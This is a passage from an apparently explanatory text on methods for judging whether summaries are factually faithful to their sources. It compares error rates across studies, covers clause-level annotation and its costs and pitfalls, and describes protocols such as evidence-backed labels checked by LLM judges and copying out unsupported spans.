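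Error rates still differ between studies that judge summaries sentence by sentence. In FRANK, 26.5% of the pointer-generator's CNN/DailyMail summaries were incorrect, as were 62.6% of the bottom-up system's. Falke and colleagues had found 8% and 25% for the same two kinds of system under the same rule. FRANK's list of error types probably accounts for part of the difference, because it includes bad grammar and unclear pronouns. Pronoun errors alone made up 39% of the pointer-generator's errors.

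### Smaller units and their costs

In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged 120 long summaries of stories and medical papers, both as a whole and clause by clause. When they judged clauses, the standard deviation between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 for the stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the medical papers. Part of this improvement comes from averaging many answers into the clause score, which partly cancels random differences.

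Asking more questions takes more time, but annotators get faster as they come to know the text. Without highlighted hints, they needed a median of 116 seconds for each of the first five clauses and 41 seconds per clause overall. A headline has only two or three clauses, so splitting it into separate questions should add little to the time a worker already spends reading the article.

To save money on long summaries, Krishna and colleagues suggest judging a random half of the clauses, which ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them. This works for an average but not for the all-or-nothing rule, because a worker who checks half of the clauses will miss a summary's only unsupported clause half the time.

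Splitting can also create errors, because a sentence taken out of context may be impossible to check. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation". They had a language model look for statements that were unclear on their own, and it removed about 42% of the examples they had collected. Splitting can hide errors too. Suppose the port's union talks did fail, but only a week after the layoffs. "The port laid off dockworkers" and "union talks failed" are then both supported, but the headline "Port lays off dockworkers after union talks fail" is wrong. Whoever splits the headline has to keep the order of events as a separate claim.

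Newer protocols are designed to make careless answers harder. In the study that the green jackets example comes from, Ding and colleagues had annotators give evidence and reasons whenever they called a sentence unfaithful. The software accepted a label only if it matched the annotator's answers to intermediate questions, such as whether the document supported the sentence. Five LLM judges then checked the labels, and a label was flagged as a possible mistake if even one judge disagreed with it.

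A simpler option for headlines needs no splitting. Goyal and Durrett asked Mechanical Turk workers to copy the unsupported part of each one-sentence summary into a text box, or to enter a set phrase if the whole summary was correct. With this method, a worker who notices the union talks in the port headline has to write them down and can't excuse them just because the number of dockworkers is right. The method doesn't help if the worker never notices the talks.
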